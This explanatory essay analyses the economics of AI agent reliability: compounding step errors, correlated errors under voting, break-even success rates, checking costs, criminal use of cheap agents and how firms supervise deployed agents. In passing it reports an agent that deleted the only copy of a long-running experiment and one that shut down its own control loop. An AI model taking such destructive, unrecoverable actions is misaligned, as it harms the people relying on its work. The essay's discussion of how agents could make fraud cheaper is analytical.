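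The experiment is strong evidence that p^n isn't a fundamental limit for language models, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step was about equally easy, and a short summary contained everything the model needed to know. Someone processing invoices may not know the steps in advance, and the relevant fact may be in an email from last month. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one, and that some important tasks may be hard to split this way.

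### Steps that are too small

The method fails on a slightly different puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than a million. As in the Hanoi experiment, the model received the strategy and made one move per call.

Most moves were easy, but a few were so hard that the model got them wrong more than half the time. On these it typically chose a correct move and then miscopied the board, for example by leaving one piece out of a long row of identical red ones. Voting can't correct an error that most of the votes share. Later calls can't repair it either, because each receives only the current position, from which the model can't tell that a piece is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

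A method called LEAD gives the model more context where it seems to need it. The model first chooses the next move several times, and the system accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they differ, the model plans eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. The system discards plans that contradict the moves already made, then counts each remaining plan as a vote for the next move until one option leads by three votes.

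The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle.

| Model | Pieces per side | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 pieces per side but solved 96% of those with 16. The shorter puzzle was harder because it happened to contain a move that this model was especially likely to get wrong. The model got that move right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

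LEAD uses more tokens than ordinary voting, about five times as many for o4-mini at n = 13. It can also miss a hard move if all the first answers make the same error. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers from 17 to 70.

The result suggests that splitting tasks as finely as possible isn't always best. Starting each segment fresh keeps earlier errors out of the model's context, where they would make new ones more likely, but it also removes information that could reveal mistakes. If the invoice agent's model is given only an amount and an account number, it can't detect that the invoice is a duplicate. A segment should probably be short enough to check and repeat easily, but long enough to include the information that would expose a mistake.

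### Errors that every copy shares

Retries and votes only work if errors are at least partly random. In the 50-step task with a perfect checker, the agent might fail every try on 5% of the segments and make only random errors on the rest. A single try at a segment would still succeed 90.4% of the time on average, but three tries per segment would complete the whole task only 77% of the time instead of 99.6%. The perfect checker would detect the failure. If the agent relied on a vote among copies of itself instead, the copies would agree on the wrong answer and the task would appear to be finished.

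*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation weakens a vote. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

By this measure, N voters with an average correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from nine developers on a mixture of tests, so together they are worth about two independent voters.

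Using different models therefore helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98% of questions, but the vote missed correct answers that too few models chose.

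Choosing among models' answers cannot help when all the answers are wrong. Josef Chen tested 67 models on maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems and some may have had faulty answer keys, but the measured rate was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A company can better estimate how much voting could help by counting the cases where all its models fail than by measuring how often two of them disagree.

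Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of equally capable models and found that the more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The gains were small, at about one question in a hundred on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The largest reduction was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the more diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on more questions. That could still be useful to a company, because it can pass an undecided case to a person but won't notice a wrong majority answer.

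Arbuzov and colleagues describe a case in which voting among a single model's answers raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the errors there were close to independent. They also cite evidence that the gain shrinks as a model gets better at answering in one try. Presumably, more of the remaining errors are ones the model makes every time.

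### Actions that an agent cannot retry

To retry a step, an agent must also be able to return to the state it started from. In the Hanoi experiment, votes were only text, and no disk moved until voting ended. Carlini's agents worked in disposable containers and kept every version of the code. One of them accidentally shut down all the command-line programs on its machine, including the loop that kept it running, but recovering presumably took no more than a restart. Retrying could not undo the damage done by the agent described earlier, which deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

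Suppose the last step in each of the 50-step task's five segments takes effect immediately and can't be undone, like releasing a payment or sending an email. The agent can still have the other 45 steps checked and repeat them, but it gets only one chance at each of these five. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task can succeed at most about 95% of the time (0.99^5).

The remedy is to check these steps before they take effect. For example, several copies of the model could each propose the payment, and the system could release it only when one version is two votes ahead of any other. If the copies' errors were independent, this would reduce the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. But if they all misread the same blurred invoice, the vote would not catch the error. The firm would then need evidence from another source, such as the purchase order or a person's approval,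 which would add to its costs.

Some errors only show up after the agent has acted. A supplier's reply may be the first sign that an email went to the wrong address, and a customer may notice a wrong refund before the company does. A company can limit the damage from such errors by capping the size of payments, or by delaying their release by a day so that there is more time to cancel them.

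## What success rate makes an agent worth using

An agent that fails a quarter of the time can be worth using for one job and ruinous for another, depending on four quantities that a user can estimate in money: V, the value of a success; L, the loss from a failure that nobody notices in time; c, the cost of one attempt; and W, the net value of the best alternative, such as having an employee do the job.

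If the agent's task success rate is s, using it is worth sV − (1 − s)L − c on average. Setting this equal to W and solving for s gives the break-even success rate, the lowest rate at which using the agent pays better than the alternative:

break-even success rate = (W + L + c) / (V + L)

Suppose a job is worth £100 to a firm. An employee who always gets it right costs £40, so W is £60, and an attempt by the agent costs £2. If an unnoticed failure costs £50, the agent has to succeed 75% of the time. If a failure costs £1,000, perhaps because a payment goes to the wrong account, the required success rate rises to 97%. But if nobody would otherwise do the job and failures do no harm, W and L are both zero, and a success rate of 2% is enough.

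The table converts these rates into per-step success rates for a task of 50 steps, using p^n.

| Loss from a failure (L) | Alternative | Break-even success rate | Per-step rate needed | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | None (W = 0) | 2% | 92.5% | 1 in 13 steps |
| £50 | None (W = 0) | 35% | 97.9% | 1 in 48 steps |
| £50 | Employee (W = £60) | 75% | 99.4% | 1 in 170 steps |
| £1,000 | None (W = 0) | 91% | 99.81% | 1 in 540 steps |
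| £1,000 | Employee (W = £60) | 97% | 99.93% | 1 in 1,400 steps |

The firm in the last row needs an agent that makes errors about 100 times less often than the agent the user in the first row needs. If errors cluster in the same runs, as they often do, the per-step rates are somewhat too strict, but the break-even rates in the third column don't depend on how errors are distributed.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate a user can accept:

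1 − s = (V − W − c) / (V + L)

The numerator is what the firm gains when the agent succeeds in place of the employee, here £38. The denominator is the difference in value between a success and a failure. When failures are expensive, using a cheaper agent barely lowers the success rate the firm needs. With L at £1,000, an agent that cost nothing would need a success rate of 96.4%, compared with 96.5% for one that cost £2 per attempt. The 99% threshold that the Oliver Wyman article proposed for most business processes would be right for this firm if a failure cost about £3,700, or 37 times the value of a success.

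Employees make mistakes too. If the employee gets 2% of jobs wrong and each mistake costs £1,000, W falls from £60 to £38, and the agent's break-even rate falls from 97% to 95%. A firm that compares an agent with a perfect employee will reject some agents that would save it money.

### Paying someone to check

Checking the agent's work limits the loss from a failure but takes someone's time. Let h be the cost of checking one result. If the checker catches every error and the employee redoes each rejected job, the break-even success rate becomes

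(c + h) / (V − W)

L drops out because the checks catch every failure. V − W is £40, the cost of the employee, so if a check costs £10, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 30%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns the firm an average of £84 per job, compared with £60 from the employee alone. Without checks, the same agent would lose the firm an average of £12 per job if L were £1,000.

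The Oliver Wyman article also claimed that having to check every output cancels the gain in efficiency. For an agent with a 90% success rate, that would be true here only if a check cost at least £34, almost as much as doing the job. Checks may cost that much in work such as legal analysis, where the checker has to read all the same documents, but this is less likely when a glance at the purchase order is enough.

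Once an agent is reliable enough, the firm can stop checking its work, because a check saves more than it costs only when the agent's failure rate is above h / (W + L). If L is £50, the firm should stop checking once the agent's success rate passes 91%, and if L is £1,000, once it passes 99%.

These figures assume a perfect checker. If the checker misses a fifth of the errors and L is £1,000, the break-even rate rises from 30% to 89%. This is because missed errors cost the firm an average of £200 per failed job, far more than the check does.

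If a program can check the result at almost no cost, the firm can have the agent try again instead of calling the employee. An agent with success rate s needs 1/s attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, each success costs c/s. At a 10% success rate that is £20, half the cost of the employee, and the agent breaks even at 5%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and agents often fail the same task every time, so a firm should limit the number of attempts and give the remaining jobs to the employee.

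Checking an agent's work can make it worth using even if it usually fails. The firm in the example needs a success rate of 75% without checks but only 30% with them. OpenAI's agents, which have a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, would therefore be worth using only with checks.

### How costs grow with the length of the task

So far c has been treated as fixed, but longer tasks need more computing. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether agents' costs were growing faster than the length of the tasks they could do. If so, METR's chart would show what agents can do with heavy spending, and affordable agents would fall further behind it over time.

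Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the time a person would take, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120. At their most economical task lengths, models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost much more. GPT-5's rate rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

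Ord read these costs off a published chart with only a few models, and noted that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, which is older and more expensive. The method also makes the hourly rate look too high. It divides the spending limit at which a model reaches a given horizon by the length of that horizon, but the limit has to cover the longest tasks that affect the estimate. For example, the budget for a four-hour task might be divided by a horizon of an hour and a half.

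Token counts from METR's individual runs give much lower costs. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median run cost $1.29. For leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise as horizons grew. Even if spending on each task had been limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon would have doubled about every three months. These figures may understate agents' costs, because agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. But they measure the cost of actual runs, so they are better evidence than Ord's figures on whether agents have become less affordable.

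The cost of a success can still rise faster than the length of the task, because an agent fails more often on longer tasks and needs more attempts. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, combines this effect with the price of computing. By default it assumes that a step costs $0.22 and that the agent takes 80 steps to do what a person does in an hour, which comes to $17.60, while the person costs $150. The agent's 50% horizon, H, is five hours. With a constant hazard rate, a task of t hours takes 2^(t/H) attempts on average, so the longest task on which the agent is cheaper than a person is

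t = H × log₂(R)

where R is the person's hourly cost divided by the agent's. With the default values R is 8.5 and t is about 15 hours. The table shows how this limit changes, both with a constant hazard and with the Weibull curve that the calculator offers as an alternative. In the rows with human review, a person spends 20% of the task's length checking each attempt.

| Assumptions | Limit with constant hazard | Limit with Weibull curve (k = 0.7) |
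|---|---|---|
| Default values, no human review | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| Computing at a tenth of the price, no human review | 32 hours | 71 hours |
| Default values, human review | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Free computing, human review | 12 hours | 17 hours |
| Horizon of 10 hours, human review | 17 hours | 21 hours |

When people check the agent's work, their time costs more than the computing, so making computing free would extend the limit on task length by only a few hours. With human review and a constant hazard, the limit is about 1.7 times the horizon, so doubling the horizon doubles the limit. An agent with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks has a limit of over a week and a half of work, but the two-hour horizon implied by OpenAI's internal results gives a limit of only about three hours.

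This limit applies only to a task that the agent must do in one piece. Under the default values, a 15-hour job with human review costs about $5,700 per success, compared with $2,250 for a person to do it. If the firm can split the job into five three-hour pieces and check each one, the cost falls to about $1,080. The argument that long tasks are bound to be uneconomic is therefore strong only for work that nobody can judge until the end.

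Computing is also becoming cheaper quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. A firm's bill should shrink if it needs only last year's abilities, but may not if it always buys the newest model.

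### Which steps to hand over

A firm can give some steps of a job to an agent and leave others to people, and the way success rates multiply across steps affects which division is cheapest. Kremer (1993) showed in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* how the same multiplication could shape wages and firms. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other components worked.

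In Kremer's model, production consists of n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 may mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is the amount of capital, α determines how much extra capital adds, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly. As with per-step success rates, small differences in skill become large differences in output.

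A better worker also adds more value when the other workers are good. If a product takes 50 tasks, raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 on one of them adds 8.6% of the product's full value if q is 0.999 on all the others, but only 3.3% if it is 0.98. Kremer concludes that firms will tend to employ people of similar skill together. By the same logic, a firm gains the most from replacing a mediocre agent with a good one when the rest of its process is dependable.

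When tasks happen in sequence and workers can discard faulty items along the way, the most skilled workers should do the last tasks, because a late mistake wastes more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. This is a reason to leave the final steps of a long job to a person or the best available model. Another reason is that final steps, such as releasing a payment, often can't be undone.

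Quantity can often replace quality when the work is done by agents. If a reliable checker is available, as in the search for a proof, ten attempts by a cheap agent can replace one by a better agent. Kremer's model assumes that no such substitution is possible, so two mediocre cooks can't stand in for one good one. The model therefore fits agents best where there is no reliable checker or where the agent gets only one try.

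Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the same multiplication to automation. In their model, a worker whose tasks are partly automated uses the time saved to do the remaining tasks better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, automating some tasks well makes the others more valuable, and workers' income can rise. Automating several tasks together can also be profitable when automating any one of them alone would not be. They conclude that forecasts that only count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

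Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the cost of checking. In their model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps before a person checks the last result. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is

time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where q is now the AI's success rate on each step. This is c/s again, with the person's time as the cost of an attempt.

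When an AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, more attempts are needed but fewer steps have to be checked. This can make it worth giving the AI a step that it does badly. In one example, a person would take 25 units of time to do the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The AI's success rates are 95%, 30% and 90%, and checking a single attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If each step is assigned separately, it is faster for the person to do the first two and the AI to do the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and the person checks only the last result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 units. Giving the AI the second step saves time even though it fails that step 70% of the time, because the person no longer has to do or check the first step, either of which would take 25 units.

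The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a step takes 8 units by hand and checking the AI's attempt takes 6. For an isolated step, the AI needs a success rate above 75%. If two such steps are consecutive, one check covers both, and about 61% on each is enough. Gradual improvement in the AI may therefore change nothing for a while and then suddenly make it worth handing over a whole series of steps.

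Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. Where the steps that suit AI are scattered, it does a smaller share of the work. These findings are correlations, and for many occupations the order of the tasks came from a language model. However, AI's steps also tended to be next to each other in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

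The model probably overstates the benefit of long chains, because in it a check catches every error and takes the same time however long the chain is. An accountant who sees only a finished payment may not be able to tell whether the agent matched it to the right order five steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues note that chains still save time if each extra step lengthens the check only a little, but a missed error with a large L could easily outweigh the saving.

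### When a low success rate is enough

The same model applies to criminals who seek money, usually with different values. An attempt on one target seldom prevents an attempt on another, so W can be close to zero. L can also be small, because victims bear most of the harm and a fraudulent message that nobody believes does the sender little harm. If both are zero, the break-even rate is c/V, the 2% in the first row of the table.

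Criminals have two further advantages that aren't in the formula. First, they can check results at almost no cost, because a fraudster knows the fraud worked when the money arrives, whereas a company has to pay a supplier to find out whether an invoice was processed correctly. Second, clustered failures matter much less to criminals, because they can give up on a target and try another, while a company whose agent fails on the same invoice every time still has to process it.

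The best evidence of how low a success rate criminals can tolerate comes from email spam. In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy over 26 days. Roughly 10,500 computers visited the copied site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails. The purchases would have brought in $2,732.

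Even so, the campaign would probably have lost money if the spam had been sent at the market price of around $80 per million emails. With an average sale of about $100, breaking even would have required one sale per 1.25 million emails, ten times the measured rate. If the pharmacy kept half the revenue, it would have required twenty times the measured rate. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so avoided paying the market price. They warned against generalising from their numbers, and 28 purchases are few, but the true rate would have to be more than ten times their estimate for hired spam to be profitable.

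Legitimate businesses can also tolerate low success rates. Direct mail advertisers have typically received responses to about 2% of their letters, which is profitable if a letter costs 25 cents and a customer is worth more than $12.50. An agent that looks for sales leads or for bugs in a company's own software might be worthwhile at a similar rate, as long as its failures are easy to discard.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examined fraud in which the first email is cheap but each reply leads to a long conversation. If a failed attempt costs C and a successful one brings a net gain of G, attacking everyone pays only if the share of people who would eventually pay is greater than

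C / (G + C)

This is the break-even formula with W and L at zero, since V equals G + C. If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each payer has to be at least 99 times the cost of an attempt.

Most people who reply never send any money, and each of them wastes the fraudster's time. Herley suggests that this is why the emails tell such implausible stories. Sceptical people ignore them, so those who reply are more likely to pay. The fraudster loses some possible victims but avoids many fruitless conversations. Herley also calculates that when the share of possible victims falls tenfold, the number a fraudster can profitably find may fall a thousandfold, because those who remain are too hard to distinguish from everyone else.

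Cheap agents could weaken this protection. If a conversation takes £20 of a fraudster's time and a victim loses £2,000, at least 1% of conversations must succeed for the fraudster to break even. If an agent could hold the conversation for 50p, the threshold would fall to 0.025%, so the agent could be a tenth as persuasive as the fraudster and still make money. Fraudsters would also have less reason to discourage sceptical people from replying, so more people might face fraud that is harder to recognise.

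### What failure costs a criminal

Criminals' costs are never zero, however. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that if they were, criminals would attack every target continuously. These costs include finding victims and turning access into money, and they should be averaged over all attempts, including failures. Most kinds of attack require some effort for each target. The few that require none are conspicuous, because reaching millions of people alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

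Exposure can be added to the model as an expected cost. If each attempt has a chance r of leading to a loss K, such as an arrest or the seizure of equipment, the break-even rate becomes

(c + rK) / V

If a success is worth £100 (V), an attempt costs £2 (c) and exposure costs the criminal £100,000 (K), a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure per attempt raises the break-even success rate from 2% to 12%. At 1 in 1,000, the criminal loses money on average even if every attempt succeeds. An agent that makes thousands of clumsy attempts may therefore lose its owner money, even though each attempt costs almost nothing.

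Criminals lose equipment frequently, but the loss is often minor. About 81% of the Storm computers that reported sending spam appeared on a widely used blacklist, and those added after receiving orders typically appeared on it within an hour and a half. Arrest is rarer and far more serious. Gizmodo reported in 2012 that a Nigerian fraudster had received a 12-year sentence for taking $1.3 million. One case can't show how likely arrest is, and r probably differs greatly between countries and kinds of crime.

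The difficulty of turning access into money may limit criminals even more. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves depend on accomplices to move the money out of reach. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice before transfers start to fail, and recruiting them limits the business more than stealing passwords does, so stolen bank credentials have sold for a tiny fraction of the balances they give access to.

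This shortage limits what an agent's successes are worth. If a group can cash out only ten accounts a month and already steals more than that, an agent that steals a hundred more adds almost nothing to the group's income. To raise that income, the agent would have to find more valuable accounts or help with the cashing out, which depends on people and banks it doesn't control.

L can be large for criminals too. Someone who has spent weeks gaining access to a company's network could lose that access through one careless command that alerts the defenders. If that loss is worth half as much as a success, the break-even rate is 35% even when the criminal has no better alternative. If a skilled accomplice could do the same work for a net gain of £60 out of £100, the break-even rate rises to 75%, the same as for the firm with the £40 employee.

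## What companies let agents do

If firms followed the break-even formula, they would give today's agents short jobs, pay people to check the results, and leave an agent alone only where its mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. Surveys and usage data mostly show this pattern. It is harder to tell whether firms behave this way because agents make errors, since old software, legal worries and habit could produce much the same caution.

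Official statistics are little help in measuring how companies use agents because they count firms that use any kind of AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. A firm that only uses AI to transcribe meetings counts the same as one whose agents process invoices, so the share using agents must be lower. Consultancies and software vendors publish more specific figures, but many of these firms sell agents or advice about them.

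### Short runs under supervision

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were already in production or on trial with real users. Some of the percentages cover far fewer systems because not everyone answered every question.

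Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Short limits make sense if errors compound, but the interviewed teams also set limits because some problems were complex or users needed a quick answer, so a short limit does not by itself show that a team was concerned about errors.

Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each part by itself but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect the live system.

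People do most of the checking of agents' work. Among 31 builders who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on human reviewers, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the work. In two of these teams, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the low-confidence answers, and the team checked a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the teams could not tell how often the judge was wrong despite high confidence.

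Many teams limited the damage a failure could do instead of trying to prevent every failure. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it has no permission to change the live system. Another has access only to information that the employee using it is allowed to see. Of the surveyed systems, 52% mainly serve the firm's own staff. Interviewed teams said they started with internal users because errors did less harm and an expert was usually nearby.

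Firms also seem to care little about the price of an attempt, as the formula predicts when failures are expensive. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running the model cost almost nothing compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers it assisted. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, and teams generally picked whichever model did best in their own tests.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle for people developing agents, but the survey only partly supports this. The top priority for 38% of respondents was "core technical performance", a category that combines reliability with robustness and the ability to serve more users. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. Reliability was probably the most common concern, but most respondents chose a top priority other than core technical performance.

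Everyone in this group had also launched an agent, at least as a pilot, so the 86 don't include projects that a firm's lawyers or security staff blocked. The survey is therefore poor evidence of why some firms don't use agents, though it is good evidence of how others use them. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and their own networks, and they advise against reading the percentages as estimates for all firms.

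It was also hard to get a representative sample of builders for later surveys. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) has 80 valid responses from people who build agents for software engineering, 55 of whom were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Berkeley figures are also over a year old. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months, they are now about ten times as long as when the survey closed, and builders have probably removed some of those ten-step limits.

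### How long users leave an agent alone

Usage data can show what people do with an agent rather than what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought smaller jobs.

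Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. A user who needs a 95% success rate should delegate much shorter tasks than one who accepts 50%, so the gap is weak evidence that users are too cautious.

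Anthropic's better argument for its conclusion is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed as well as the models' abilities. Reliability could still be the cause, because users have different break-even rates and take time to notice that a model is better, so a better model would persuade only some of them at a time.

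Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but experienced users more often let it run without any approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had apparently switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

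Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. If this share also holds for experienced users, they step in for that reason in about 3% of turns. The true error rate could be much higher, because users who have turned off approvals won't see every mistake.

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Such a question can prevent a wrong assumption from spoiling the whole run, although Anthropic can't tell whether Claude asks at the right moments.

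Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, like restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see what happens later in a customer's systems.

At a rate of 0.8%, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^100) if such actions were spread evenly. They are probably concentrated in a few kinds of agent, such as those that write to customers, while most coding runs may contain none.

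Humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on very simple ones. This can still fit the break-even model, even though agents presumably fail more on complex tasks, because approving hundreds of actions one by one is tedious and checking the finished work may be less work. Anthropic also suggests that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

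### Why coding came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few percent. This somewhat exaggerates coding's lead, because a programming job takes many actions and each one is counted separately. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic report that analysed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

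Anthropic's engineers rely on agents more than most. In a securities filing in October 2026, reported by Infobae, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. That figure measures code, not the engineers' work, which increasingly consists of directing Claude and reviewing what it writes. Anthropic also has an unusually strong reason to use Claude, because it sells it. In an earlier internal comparison, Claude's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Engineers' greater trust in a better agent would explain both changes, but staff may also have learned to write better instructions.

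In terms of the break-even formula, coding errors are easy to check for and cause small losses. A compiler or a set of tests can expose many mistakes within minutes, and a programmer can restore the previous version of a file. Pan and colleagues describe coding as rare in this respect. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals, by contrast, may learn of an error only after money is lost or a patient's approval arrives late.

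As with insurance, mistakes in payments, refunds and legal advice can go unnoticed. A customer who receives too large a refund may say nothing, though a supplier will complain about a missing payment. A mistake in a contract can stay hidden until there is a dispute. In the Berkeley interviews, teams whose agents dealt with outsiders often limited the agents to chosen documents and a fixed sequence of actions, and required a person to approve the critical steps.

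Whether a company lets an agent do something seems to depend more on the task than on the industry. Of the surveyed systems whose field was known, 44% were in finance and banking and 48% were in technology (a system could count in both). A bank can use an agent to gather the documents for a loan and still leave the decision to an employee.

Coding may also lead because programmers already work with text files and command lines, which agents can use without new connections to old business software. Programmers are the people who build agents, too, so they adopt them early. Errors and integration both cause the least trouble in coding, so its success can't show which of the two holds back other fields.

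Some firms learn that a system isn't good enough only after trying it. In 2021 the chief executive of McDonald's said that automated ordering at ten drive-through restaurants got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to help with around a fifth of them, according to CNBC. The company ended its trial with IBM in 2024, when the system was in more than 100 restaurants. McDonald's didn't publish a success rate or say that errors were the reason, though customers had posted videos of badly wrong orders. The system predated most current agents and only took orders, but even a simple task can be awkward to automate when customers are waiting and staff have to fix mistakes.

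Good results in a developer's tests don't guarantee good results in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but performed far worse in hospitals. It only made predictions, so it wasn't an agent, but a firm considering an agent likewise has to measure the success rate in the break-even formula on its own work, which takes time.

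### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

A trial inside a willing organisation can remove some of the other obstacles. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks like those its employees do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks involved designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

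Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round with newer models, which Hong reported in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

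A task passes only if the work meets every item in its rubric, so a model that meets 82% of items can still fail most tasks. If a rubric has ten items and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per item, it would do so about 1% of the time. To pass half of its tasks, it would need about 93% on each item. Real rubric items differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easier ones, so the remaining 18% could take far longer to achieve than this calculation implies.

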